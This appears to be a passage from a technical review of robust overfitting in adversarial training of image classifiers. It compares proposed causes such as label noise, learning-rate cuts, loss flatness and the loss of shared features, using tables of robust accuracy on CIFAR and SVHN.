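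Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, tested whether two remedies, temporal ensembling and weight perturbation for small-loss images, work better together than alone. They trained a ResNet-18 with each remedy and with both. The table gives mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, best (%) | CIFAR-10, last (%) | CIFAR-100, best (%) | CIFAR-100, last (%) | SVHN, best (%) | SVHN, last (%) |
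|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 48.0 | 42.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.0 | 49.0 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 45.8 | 39.7 |
| Weight perturbation | 50.4 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| Both | 50.7 | 50.5 | 27.1 | 26.6 | 51.6 | 49.9 |

Combining them adds almost nothing to weight perturbation alone, as one would expect if both interrupt the same process. This doesn't prove that they do, because weight perturbation leaves a drop of only half a point on CIFAR-10, so a second method has little left to correct.

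Both remedies made the network fit its training images less confidently. By the end of plain AT, more than 40% of attacked training images had a loss below 0.5, meaning the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 61%. With weight perturbation the share was about 20%, and with temporal ensembling it was in between. Hameed and Buesser tracked confidence and loss but not flatness, so their comparison does not show whether the two remedies also produce similar loss surfaces.

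On SVHN, temporal ensembling made no difference. Hameed and Buesser explain that it starts near the first learning-rate cut, after the network has fitted the images confidently. Dong, Xu and colleagues had cut the SVHN drop from 8.4 points to 0.8 with the same method, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and lowering it gradually. Softer targets seem to help only if they are introduced before the network has memorised the hard targets.

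### Labels that the attack makes wrong

The attack could also make some labels wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) point out in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that an attacked image keeps the clean image's label, even if the perturbation makes the image more ambiguous. Suppose an attack changes pictures of cats so that 10% of them should have a different label based on how they now look. Training still labels them all "cat", so 10% of the labels are effectively wrong.

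They prove a lower bound on this noise that, for small budgets, grows with ε and shrinks as the original images become clearer. The proof assumes that the true probability of the correct class curves upwards in every direction around each image. That is doubtful for a clear image, where this probability is already near its maximum. Their experiments support the account better than the theorem does.

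In one experiment, researchers used a network they had already trained adversarially to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on the fixed perturbed images by ordinary training. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose markedly. It didn't rise when they trained on clean images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even when the noise was strong enough to make the overall test error comparable.

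Training on fixed images removes one source of non-smooth gradients. The perturbations don't respond to the weights, so the loss has no kinks from jumps between worst perturbations. The model still overfit, so kinks from the attack are unnecessary for at least this form of overfitting, though the experiment used a small dataset and twice the usual perturbation budget. The result doesn't rule out a role for flatness, because the loss on a fixed set of images can still become sharp, and the paper's evidence concerns test error.

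Dong, Liu and Shang also ran adversarial training for far longer than usual. In a fairly large Wide ResNet with a fixed learning rate, robust test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it rose without falling again, and in a small one it fell throughout. Ordinary training shows the same double descent when many labels are wrong. The large network's recovery can be used to test the flatness account. If sharpness causes the decline in robustness, the loss surface should flatten again, or at least stop getting sharper, as robustness recovers.

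If wrong labels cause robust overfitting, more accurate labels should reduce the drop in robust accuracy late in training. One experiment used soft labels from an earlier adversarially trained network, with the temperature and mixing weight that best predicted the labels of attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the drop fell from 5.9 points to 0.3, compared with 2.4 for soft labels with standard settings. The accuracy of the labels therefore seems to matter as well as their softness, although the tuned labels also gave less weight to the one-hot label (20% instead of 50%).

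Wrong labels can reduce robustness even without adversarial training. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when a network memorises mislabelled handwritten digits, its error under attack rises much faster than its error on clean images. One possible explanation involves the inputs rather than the weights. A network that memorises a mislabelled image gives the wrong answer in a small region around it, and an attacker can push nearby test images into that region.

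An experiment by Stutz and colleagues complicates this account. When they gave random labels to 20% of the training examples, the loss was flatter and the drop in robust accuracy slightly smaller than in plain AT. If label noise always caused robust overfitting by sharpening the loss, the loss should have been sharper and the drop larger. The effect may depend on whether the wrong labels stay the same, since a network can memorise a fixed wrong label but not one that changes at every step.

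### The learning-rate cut and the balance with the attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a contest between an attacker that raises the loss and a trainer that lowers it. At a high learning rate, the trainer can't fit every pattern the attacker adds, and robustness levels off. Lowering the learning rate lets the trainer make finer adjustments and memorise those patterns.

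On CIFAR-10, robustness had not declined by the end of training if the learning rate was never cut, but it declined soon after a cut at any of the epochs tried. Larger cuts at epoch 100, up to a factor of 20, made the decline worse. In another test, attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 were saved and shown to later versions of the same network. Those versions classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly without a cut, but most of them correctly after one.

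Robust overfitting probably doesn't require a cut in the learning rate. The double-descent runs used a fixed rate and still showed a decline, as did the runs by Xiao and colleagues at a fixed rate of 0.01. All of these results are consistent with an explanation based on a low learning rate, whether the rate was cut or was low from the start.

Wang and colleagues also explain how memorisation could help an attacker at test time. If an attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training picture of a cat, and the network learns to call the result "cat", it links that pattern to the wrong class. An attacker can then strengthen the pattern in a test picture of a dog to make the network answer "cat". If this explanation is right, and attacks often turned training cats into dogs before the learning-rate cut, they should turn more test dogs into cats after it. Across pairs of classes, the correlation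 between these two kinds of error grew steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one.

Of the proposed causes, a low learning rate is the one that could most clearly act through sharpness, because the constant-rate runs of Feng and Paudice suggested that cutting the rate lets the loss become sharper. But the cut also lets the model fit the training data more closely, and the sharpness could be a side effect of that.

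Wang and colleagues measured flatness for one of their remedies, a penalty added after the learning-rate cut that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of its own. With the penalty, robust accuracy declined less, and plots of the loss at the last checkpoint were flatter for both the network and the averaged copy. The penalty also softens the training targets, so part of the flattening could come from lower confidence. Combined with a gentler cut, it gave a ResNet-18 a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 51.1% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the last, compared with 47.5% and 42.3% for plain AT.

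Another of their remedies could separate the explanations more clearly. It keeps the same learning-rate schedule but strengthens the training attack, for example from 8/255 to 12/255, after the learning rate is cut. This also reduced the decline. If the loss is as sharp as under plain AT, sharpness could not be the cause. If the loss is flat, the stronger attack might be working by flattening it or by making the images harder to fit. The flatness plots cover only the penalty on predictions, so this comparison has not been made.

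### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues (2025) propose that a network first learns features shared between classes, then drops them as it overfits to lower its training loss further. For example, wheels help to separate cars and trucks from birds and cats. But a wheel also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which increases the loss when the label is one-hot.

To measure this, they multiply each feature in the network's last hidden layer by its weight for the correct class and average the results over the attacked test images in that class. They then compute the cosine similarity between each pair of classes and add up the positive values. A higher total means the network relies more on shared features.

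| Training budget | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) | Shared features, best | Shared features, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The total falls sharply between the best and last checkpoints. It barely changes at a budget of 2/255, where overfitting is mild, or when the network learns from another network's soft labels. Wei and colleagues also found that the total falls on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under an ℓ2 budget, and in a small Vision Transformer.

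For budgets above 8/255, they argue that robust overfitting weakens because the network learns fewer shared features. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the decline was greatest at a budget of about 10/255. This peak is hard to reconcile with the stability bounds, whose ε term keeps growing with the budget. But part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In the table, the drop is 11%, 12% and 10% of the best robust accuracy, so networks trained with larger budgets may lose fewer points mainly because their best accuracy is lower.

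Wei and colleagues' theoretical model doesn't fully reproduce robust overfitting either. They prove that, in a linear classifier with three classes, adversarial training with a large enough perturbation budget gives no weight to features shared between classes, although using them would improve robust accuracy. The proof uses the true distribution of the data, so accuracy would fall on training and test images alike, whereas in robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They add memorisation to explain this rise.

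The network could be losing shared features because it memorises its training images, since fitting one-hot labels more closely means suppressing the scores of all other classes. Soft labels preserve the features, but they also limit confidence and reduce memorisation. A stronger test would preserve shared features while letting the network fit its training images as closely as it does with one-hot labels. The paper compares features and robustness but doesn't measure flatness, so it doesn't show whether dropping shared features makes the loss landscape sharper.

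### Added and generated images

Extra data should weaken several of these causes, because a network that sees each image less often is less likely to memorise it. Rice and colleagues largely removed the decline by adding unlabelled images, and Rebuffi and colleagues raised robust accuracy by adding generated images.

Stutz and colleagues measured flatness in networks trained with extra unlabelled images. The extra images made the loss much flatter and removed the drop in robust test accuracy, but robust error on the training images was also about four times as high as with plain adversarial training. Because both flatness and fit changed, the comparison can't separate their effects on the drop.

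More data doesn't always prevent a decline. Liu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned already robust networks with additional images at a low learning rate of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.0% to 55.5% after five epochs, but they report that performance began to decay after that with plain adversarial training. Giving less weight to hard images, and pulling predictions on attacked images towards those on clean ones, raised the five-epoch result to 57.0%. They did not measure flatness in these runs.

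Robust overfitting was also weaker when Dong, Liu and Shang built training sets from the images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently. Generated images could therefore help partly because they are easy to classify, as well as because there are many of them. Separating the two effects would require comparing generated sets of equal size whose images differ in how easy they are to classify.

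In 2025, Wei and colleagues showed that the drop still occurs on the standard datasets, including with a transformer. Their results don't settle what happens in robust training on millions of generated images. A network that saw each generated image only once could not lower its training loss by memorising them, because it would never see them again. A late fall in test robustness would then need another explanation, such as a difference between generated and real images. Large runs of this kind could test the flatness account by showing whether the loss still sharpens when there is almost nothing to memorise.
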